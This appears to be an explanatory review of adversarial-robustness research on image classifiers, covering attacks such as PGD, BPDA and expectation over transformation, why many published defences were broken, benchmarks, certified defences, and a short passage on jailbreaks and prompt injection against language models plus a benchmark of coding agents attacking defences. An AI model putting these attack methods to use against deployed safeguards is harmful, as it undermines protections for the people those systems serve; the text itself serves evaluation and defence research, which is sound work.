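# Why published adversarial-robustness results often fail in deployed systems

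## What does a published robustness result claim?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to cause a wrong one. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and later also in malware scanners, fraud detection, vehicles, content moderation and language models. By 2004, spammers could already get past simple filters by adding innocent words to their emails. The modern literature began about a decade later and had grown to more than 3,000 papers by 2020, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

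A typical paper on defences reports its result as a percentage. These defences have often performed poorly in products, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) judged in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that the proposed solutions "remain mainly academic". Whether a failure in use counts against the published result depends on what the percentage measured, which was usually something narrow.

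### One altered image

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) found that a change a person can hardly perceive could make a network misclassify an image. The researchers searched for the change that most increased the network's error. The same change also fooled a second network trained on different data.

The best-known picture of the effect comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and the image classifier GoogLeNet, and they computed, for every number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). Then they moved every number by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

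η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the loss and η the change added to the image. The amount ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees the same panda, but according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

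Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by simple addition. Suppose part of a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·m·n. This increase grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε, and a small colour photograph supplies more than 100,000 inputs.

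### The budget and the score

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In most image research, the limit on what the attacker can change is a perturbation budget (ε), the largest change the evaluation allows under a stated distance. The two most common distances are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel value, but each only slightly. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, so an L2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixel values if the rest stay nearly the same.

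For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The L-infinity budget lets an attacker shift each value by up to eight units on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A robustness score therefore means very little without its distance measure and ε.

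The quantity that researchers would like to know is the share of test images on which the model is right whatever the attacker does within the budget:

(1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bracket counts 1 if the model f gives the correct label for every permitted change δ, and 0 otherwise. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and provably hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run some attacks and report the share of test images the model still labels correctly as its robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it. A weak attack, or a good one with badly chosen settings, makes a model look more robust than it is.

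The threat model also specifies the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and other internals, and can compute gradients as Goodfellow and colleagues did. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the winning label. An attacker who can't even query the model can try a transfer attack by crafting an adversarial example on a substitute model and hoping it works on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits, using an ordinary network and one hardened by some training against attacks. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum argue that "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse, because attackers also differ in what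 they know about the training data, the training procedure and the defence. In their survey, knowledge of the data or the training made up for much of a transfer attacker's lack of access to the target.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The one-step attack on the panda is cheap but crude, since the direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop doing so halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the direction at each. The attacker begins at a random point within the budget, finds the gradient of the loss there, and moves every number by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. If any number now lies further than ε from its original value, the attacker pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projection". Then the cycle repeats:

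xₜ₊₁ = Proj[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θ), y)) ]

A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255. Without projection, these steps could move a pixel value 20/255 from its starting point, so projection is needed to enforce a budget of 8/255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for treating PGD as a serious test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images and found that the runs ended at many different adversarial examples with nearly the same loss. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist nearby, but gradient methods seemed unable to find them. From these results, they conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

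The defence follows from the attack. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that are generated during the training itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. In practice, a training program runs PGD against the current model on a batch of images, computes the loss on the altered images, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and goes on to the next batch. It needs new attacks each time because every adjustment changes which alterations do harm. If the program could solve the inner part exactly and the loss came out close to zero, no permitted change to those images would fool the model. PGD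 only approximates the maximum, so a low loss is evidence that the model resists these changes but doesn't prove it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

Three other families of defence appear often in the literature. Input cleaning transforms or purifies an input before the model processes it, to try to remove the attacker's change. A detector is a separate model or rule that flags suspicious inputs or outputs. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. The share of inputs with both a certificate and a correct answer is therefore a lower bound on robustness, while testing with attacks gives an upper bound.

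### What 73.71% contains

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, because results were hard to compare and often too generous when researchers tested their own defences with their own attacks. The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and a model scores on an image only if it withstands all four.

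In April 2026, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues topped the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Its listed standard accuracy, on unaltered images, is 93.68%, and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% and 0.0%. Out of 10,000 test images, the leading model gets 632 wrong with no attacker present, and the attacks make it misclassify about 2,000 more. This is a large advance over the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard, close to the 46% they reported in 2017.

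The number was measured on 32-by-32-pixel photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. These test photographs come from the same collection as the original training set. The model was also trained on 300 million synthetic images that imitate that collection.

The claim covers one kind of change. A rotated picture, a bright sticker in one corner or a strong colour cast usually changes some pixel by more than 8/255 and so falls outside it. The benchmark's designers chose this budget so that a permitted change should never alter the true label, but that is only roughly true in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their model to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. By their criterion, 727 of the images no longer fitted their label, because some had become unrecognisable and others clearly depicted something else. Without those images,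 the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The human panel was small, but the finding suggests that the published figure somewhat understates the model's robustness.

A RobustBench result also depends on which attacks were run and which models the leaderboard admits. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because standard attacks often fail on such models even when they are no more robust. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks on the remaining models, and the leaderboard lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure. The two figures are the same for the top entry, so nobody has yet submitted a stronger attack on it.

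The published accuracy is measured against an attacker with full white-box access, and in this respect the test is stricter than many products need. A company that keeps its model on a server and returns only a label denies attackers the gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under the black-box and transfer attacks they tried.

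Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as a successful attack, so mistaking a truck for a car counts as much as mistaking it for a frog. The people who run a product rarely weight errors equally, because errors have different consequences. A payment system that blocks a legitimate customer does a different kind of harm from one that lets a thief through. Robust accuracy is also measured with every input under attack, and standard accuracy with none. Real traffic is somewhere in between, and neither score measures what proportion of inputs are attacks.

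The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy, extra training data, architecture and place of publication, but not how long the model takes to answer. A smaller network by Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 71.59% robust accuracy with 79 million parameters, beating the previous record-holder, which has 267 million. It ranks third because the table is ordered by robust accuracy, but it might be a better choice than the top two for a service that has to answer within a few milliseconds.

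### The same claim for language models

Language models have no accepted counterpart to ε. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it, so the number of altered characters is a poor measure of whether an attack is "small". Research on their safeguards usually focuses on the attack's outcome instead. The attack may be a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to break its rules, or a prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or email. The main reported figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

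Suppose a developer takes 500 jailbreak prompts already in circulation, submits them to a chatbot with a new safeguard, and finds that the chatbot complies with ten. The attack success rate is 2%. Like the 73.71%, this figure depends on which prompts were on the list, how many tries each one got, and who or what decided whether an answer counted as compliance. It also leaves out the harmless requests that the safeguard now blocks, so a chatbot that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

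The language-model figure is weaker than the image figure in one respect. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, but it computes new alterations from the responses of each model it tests. A static attack set is a list of known attacks that researchers reuse unchanged against each new defence, so none of them are aimed at the particular safeguard being tested. A low score shows that those 500 prompts mostly fail, but it doesn't measure how often someone would succeed by rewriting them after each refusal. Repeated attempts alone can make a success likely. If each new attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 87% of the time.

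### Three ways a result can fail in use

Some results were false even in the laboratory. These papers reported high robust accuracy because their attacks were too weak, and better attacks under the same rules lower the figure. RobustBench lists four published defences with a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, although all four classify about nine in ten unaltered images correctly. The error can also be smaller and affect models near the top of the ranking. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) added an operation to an adversarially trained model and reported that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, then a record. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, later cut the figure to 68.94%, below the original model's score. The same operation on the current top entry gives 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an adaptive attack. RobustBench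 ranks this version second because it uses the lowest known figure, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and calls it the most robust model on the list.

Other results were true, but under a threat model that does not match the product. Testing with stronger attacks under the same threat model would not reveal the problem, because real attackers are not bound by its limits. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small L-infinity and L2 changes as necessary but not sufficient. A malware writer needs to keep the program running, but has no reason to keep each number that a scanner reads within ε of its old value. Fenaux and Kerschbaum repeat an earlier complaint that the field had concentrated on abstract scenarios with no direct bearing on a security problem, and they think the complaint still partly holds. The mismatch can also overstate the risk to a deployed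 system. An attack that succeeds with full access to a model's weights, on a clean digital image, may do little to a commercial system that hides its weights and photographs the object itself.

A defence can also be impractical to deploy even when its robustness result is true and relevant. Certificates are the clearest example, since Fenaux and Kerschbaum estimate that they increase the computation for each answer by several orders of magnitude. Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, which papers tend to obscure by comparing robust models only with one another. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model reaches 99.50% accuracy on unaltered images, nearly six points more than the top RobustBench entry. Whether the added robustness justifies that loss depends on how often attacks occur. If all errors are equally harmful and the undefended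 model fails on every attacked input, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attacks exceed about 7% of traffic. Against the weaker undefended network on RobustBench's own list, the threshold is about 1.5%. Where one attack in a million can empty an account, errors are not equally harmful, and the defence may be worth having at far lower attack rates.

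## Do image defences survive attackers who know how they work?

Most published image defences have failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them, with adversarial training the main exception. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. These defences failed in the laboratory, against attackers who kept to the perturbation budget, data and level of access that the defenders had chosen.

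### Gradient masking

A defence can make the gradient useless to attacks such as PGD without removing the adversarial examples. Those attacks then fail, and the model looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The effect appears even in a classifier that takes a single number x between 0 and 1, rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5. At x = 0.62, the rounded value is 0.6, so the output is "yes". A tiny move in either direction leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient there is exactly zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so an attack that starts at 0.62 stays there and the evaluation counts the input as robust. Yet lowering x by 0.2 gives 0.42, which rounds to 0.4 and changes the output to "no".

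The rounding even makes this input easier to attack. Without it, an attacker would have to lower x from 0.62 to 0.5, a change of 0.12. Because any value below 0.55 rounds to 0.5 or less, a change of slightly more than 0.07 is now enough. An attacker could find such a value by guessing, because x is a single number. Guessing rarely works on an image with thousands of values, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so attackers rely on gradients instead.

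Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced obfuscated gradients to three causes. Rounding and similar operations have no useful derivative, so the gradient is missing or wrong. Randomness inside a defence changes the gradient each time the model runs, so no single gradient reliably guides an attack. Very long computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably before it reaches the input. Some defenders broke the gradient deliberately, and others did so without noticing.

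### Approximating the blocked step and averaging over randomness

Athalye and his co-authors worked around missing gradients with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass produces the answer, and the backward pass calculates how much each input contributed to it. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, the substitute can be "output equals input", which has a derivative of 1.

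In the toy case, the attacker now knows that lowering x should lower the score. Steps of 0.02 take x to 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54, and at 0.54 the real classifier, which still rounds, outputs "no". The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so such attacks often need more steps than usual. They work much better when the real defence stays in the forward pass. When Athalye and his co-authors used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

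The standard remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). If r stands for the random choices a defence makes, the attacker draws n of them and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Attackers can defeat a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which gives a direction that works for most of them. One defence from 2018 resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. Against defences that both randomise the image and block the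 gradient, they combined averaging with a method for approximating the blocked gradient.

### Twenty-two defences, tested again

The 2018 paper covered all nine defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat model each defence's designers had set. The paper did not refute the claims of the other two, which both used adversarial training.

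Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, testing thirteen newer defences from ICLR and two other leading machine-learning conferences. By 2020 nearly all papers on defences used adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018, but all thirteen defences still did worse than their designers had claimed. The table gives ten results from the two re-evaluations. All are for CIFAR-10 except random resizing, which its designers tested on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The budget is about 8/255 in L-infinity, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

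| Defence | Re-evaluated | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros) | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves an image towards one that a generative model finds more likely) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
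| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (combines many yes/no classifiers) | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (trains several networks to disagree in their errors) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training (drops random pixels and reconstructs the image) | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
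| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector for each class) | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Breaking the ensemble diversity defence took very little ingenuity. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three random restarts to 7%. PGD failed on the last few images, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack reduced it to zero. The original evaluation had listed many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and tended to fail together.

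Other evaluations used an attack that optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives every class its own detector, and an attacker needs to fool only the detector for one wrong class. The designers' adaptive attack on one version of the defence tried to raise the scores of all the other detectors at once, which wasted most of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and his co-authors instead attacked one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. They had expected this defence to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

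Detectors failed for a related reason. "The Odds are Odd", one of the thirteen defences, reported catching 71.4% of attacks by adding random noise to each input and checking whether the model's scores changed in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images on which the model is abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the model's answer. The detector picked up both signs. The new attack altered an image until the model's scores matched those for an ordinary photograph from another class, averaging over the noise as it did so. It fooled the classifier every time without being detected.

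In three rows of the table, a defence made adversarial training worse. In the 2018 comparison, accuracy under attack was close to 50% with adversarial training alone and 30% when thermometer encoding was added. For the network used in ME-Net, it was more than 40% with adversarial training alone and 32% with the defence. With k-Winners-Take-All, it fell to almost zero. Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. If the added defence masks the gradient, it also weakens that attack, and the model learns to resist only weak attacks. A developer who adds such a defence to an adversarially trained model as an extra precaution can therefore lose protection the model already had.

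Tramèr and his co-authors sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and twelve of the teams confirmed them. Tramèr's group also wrote that they did not believe any deployed system relied on these defences. If so, the defences' false robustness results mainly harmed research, where they set the standard that later defences had to beat.

### Diffusion purification, Sabre and an ensemble

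The most prominent recent input-cleaning defences use diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise step by step. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds enough noise to mask the attacker's change, has a diffusion model rebuild a clean picture, and passes that picture to a classifier. An attacker has to trace the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps, with new random noise on every run, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most machines have. *DiffAttack* (2023) cites these obstacles to explain why AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, fails against such defences.

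Nie and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, but to save memory they estimated the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), questioned this because the estimate is only as good as the numerical solver. Later researchers used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines checkpointing with averaging over the noise, and uses PGD instead of AutoAttack. AutoAttack has a special version for randomised models, but Nie and colleagues had already found cases where this version was weaker against purification than the ordinary one.

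*ADBM* (2024) reports that under improved attacks, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is between 42% and 49% for perturbations of up to 8/255. Adding more noise during purification gives the higher figure but lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 92.4% to 87.9%. DiffPure therefore kept some robustness in this test, roughly as much as Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

Kassis and colleagues made a still stronger claim in 2025. As Talluri (2026) summarises it in *AUTO-ART*, purification collapses once an attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness, even if the system takes a majority vote over several purified copies. One version of their DiffBreak attack makes smooth, broad changes to an image, which are hard for a denoiser to separate from the picture itself. In the tests in *TARO* (2026), this version reduced the accuracy of two standard purification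 methods to 0.0%. It does not keep to an ordinary distance budget, so this result doesn't refute the figures measured at 8/255. *TARO* also proposes its own purification method, which keeps much more accuracy under the attack, but the evidence so far comes from its designers, as it did for DiffPure in 2022.

The Sabre defence shows that a large claim of robustness can rest on a small error. Sabre filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras presented it in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. They reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of the code by changing one line each time.

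In the first version, the test program applied BPDA to a filter that already had a usable gradient, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. When Carlini removed BPDA, the robust accuracy fell to 0%, and Diallo and Patras accepted this result. They then changed the defence to round every pixel value to a multiple of 0.1, the same operation as in the toy case above. Their rounding function was supposed to let a gradient through, but its slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so every attack step moved away from the adversarial examples. BPDA was appropriate here, and Carlini's attack succeeded every time with it. He ran this test on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained from the published code, because no official model was available yet.

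The third version rounded the input to the denoising network to a few fixed levels and appeared to be 90% accurate under attack. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack, then restored it for the final measurement, and the accuracy was 0%. The fourth version had no rounding, and running PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of PGD's steps, and the accuracy fell to 4%, lower than random guessing among ten classes.

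Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "adaptive attack". Diallo and Patras replied that they had used the term to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that they considered designing a new attack for Sabre outside the paper's scope. A reader who knew the usual meaning would have thought they were claiming much stronger robustness.

A defence named "Ensemble everything everywhere", also from 2024, passed two checks that many researchers would find reassuring. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but believable, and the changes needed to fool it were readable to people, as an altered image began to resemble the class that the model wrongly named. Adversarially trained models also produce readable changes, which suggest that gradients are not masked. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) nevertheless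 found masked gradients and much lower robustness than the defence's designers had claimed. ME-Net had shown the same combination of readable changes and low robustness four years earlier. These two cases suggest that readable changes are weak evidence of robustness, although evaluators as careful as Tramèr and his co-authors had counted them among their reasons for trusting the accuracy that asymmetrical adversarial training retained under attack.

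### Can software break defences automatically?

If breaking a defence always takes an expert, most defences will never get a proper test. Tramèr and his co-authors thought fully automating these tests was impossible, since for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partially broke two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors.

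Language models that write and run code are a more flexible alternative because they can in principle read a defence and adapt to it. To test them, Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after several hours of effort, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which used similar ideas in clean, simple code. A defence counted as broken if the language model's altered images cut its accuracy to less than half its normal value.

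An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only about 13% of the real defences (the paper's own counts vary between six and nine out of 51). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. It ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, and completed a one-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Where a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the fix. No model broke any of the sixteen defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

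An attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74. The two Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the 21% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what current agents can do. A "break" in this benchmark does not settle whether a defence works, because the researchers sometimes used simplified versions or settings that were not ideal. They suggested extending the method to jailbreak defences for language models, which have a much shorter history of testing.

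Talluri's AUTO-ART is less ambitious and screens models for masked gradients before running attacks that need a lot of compute. He reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many cases it missed. In his survey of earlier work, he also reports that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings, which is a reason to screen models that researchers usually trust.

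### Why peer review missed the errors

No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence is robust, because an attack nobody has tried might still break it. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the designers tried hard enough to break their own defence, usually from a written description of the attacks that failed.

The decisive mistake is often in the code, where a reader of the paper can't see it. Sabre's first fault was an unnecessary function call. The implementation of the defence based on error-correcting codes applied a function and then almost undid it with a logarithm, which should have been harmless but made the gradients numerically unstable. Another of the thirteen defences used a version of PGD that left out the sign operation. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete source code available when Athalye and his co-authors wrote. By 2020 Tramèr's group could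 obtain code for every defence they examined, but the experience with *AutoAdvExBench* shows that a reviewer who has the code may still be unable to run it in an afternoon.

Some errors were visible in the published numbers. Athalye and his co-authors listed the warning signs in 2018: one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random guesses that succeed where gradient attacks fail, accuracy that doesn't fall as the attacker is allowed larger changes to the image, and unlimited attacks that still fail on some images. Each is impossible or very unlikely if the gradient attack is working properly. Thermometer encoding, for example, was 80% accurate against its designers' white-box attack but 67% accurate against a black-box attack that used adversarial examples made on a different model.

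The simplest of these checks can be done without a computer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L-infinity budget is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Diallo and Patras reported accuracy of about 93% for Sabre at that budget. Five years earlier, a defence based on error-correcting codes had scored nearly 40% at the same budget, and its designers had presented the curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. On one set of speech recordings, Sabre was also more accurate under a 20-step attack (95.7%) than under no attack (83.6%). Diallo and Patras said this was because their filter also removes noise already in the recordings. When Carlini gave GPT-4 an established checklist and a screenshot from the Sabre paper, it found both problems. Diallo and Patras objected to the use of a language model as a judge,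 but Carlini had checked its answers himself.

Carlini partly blames incentives, because a paper that claims near-perfect robustness is more tempting to accept than one that claims a small gain. Sabre also looked better because it was compared with a badly implemented rival. On handwritten digits, its designers reported about 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training at an attack budget where the established figure is close to 90%. They attributed the gap to training with a seven-step attack instead of a forty-step one. A reviewer unfamiliar with the literature would have had no reason to question the comparison.

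Researchers get little reward for finding such errors afterwards. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that the field does not usually treat breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published refutations tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defences at once. A false result can therefore stand for years before anyone includes it in a refutation.

### Randomized smoothing and its radius

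A certificate avoids all this, because a correct proof covers every attack within its budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing became the best-known way to obtain certificates for large networks after Cohen and colleagues presented it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label takes a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer:

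R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof considers the worst possible network. When an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, but the old and new clouds overlap. The winning label loses the most votes when the network's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. In that case, its share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The proof does not depend on gradients or on how the network works inside, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

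With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 0.003, or about three-quarters of one grey level on a 0–255 scale. An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. If each altered pixel changes by 0.5 in all three colour channels, the certificate covers a change to one pixel but not to two. Altering a patch of 20 × 20 pixels by this amount affects less than 1% of the picture, but the change has length 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3, which is fifteen times the certified radius.

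More noise would enlarge the radius if p stayed the same, but covering the patch would require a σ of about 7.4. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the image. Even at σ = 0.5, the network has to recognise heavily degraded images, and when it recognises them less consistently, p falls and the radius shrinks.

The system can't compute p exactly for a deep network, so it estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If the operator wants 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, this takes 688 noisy copies even when they all receive the same label, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 688 times is just under 0.001. If the true share is 99.5%, it takes more than 3,000. Researchers commonly use 100,000. With that many copies, complete agreement and the same σ, the radius is about 1.9, so using 145 times as many copies as the minimum of 688 increases the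 radius by less than two-thirds. Each copy needs a full run of the network, which is why certificates take so much computation to use in a product.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that images close to the one the system receives get the same label. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right or that the received image is unaltered. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this limitation with their Shadow Attack. The attack makes changes that are far larger than the certified radius but hard for a person to notice, and it searches for an altered image well inside the region of a wrong class. The images around it all get the same wrong label, so the system issues a certificate with a large radius for a wrong answer. The researchers point out that these "spoofed" certificates are mathematically valid.

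Publishing the radius can also help an attacker, who can then skip changes too small to work. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses the radius to find small adversarial examples. It found them 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical change was over 10% smaller. The guarantee again held, since the successful changes lay outside the radius. But a service that returned a certificate with every answer would give attackers useful information that it could have withheld.

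Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. One problem, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a certificate does not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. They add that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than they get. They criticise how researchers present certificates, but want the field to continue working on them.

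The case for certificates is still reasonable. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and argues that certification is a way out of the endless cycle of defences and attacks. The record since 2018 supports the second claim, because new attacks cannot lower a certified figure, as they did the figures in the table above, unless the proof or the software is wrong. Software errors do occur, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Resistance to small changes is also a low standard for a product that accepts photographs from strangers, who are free to change a patch of 400 pixels.

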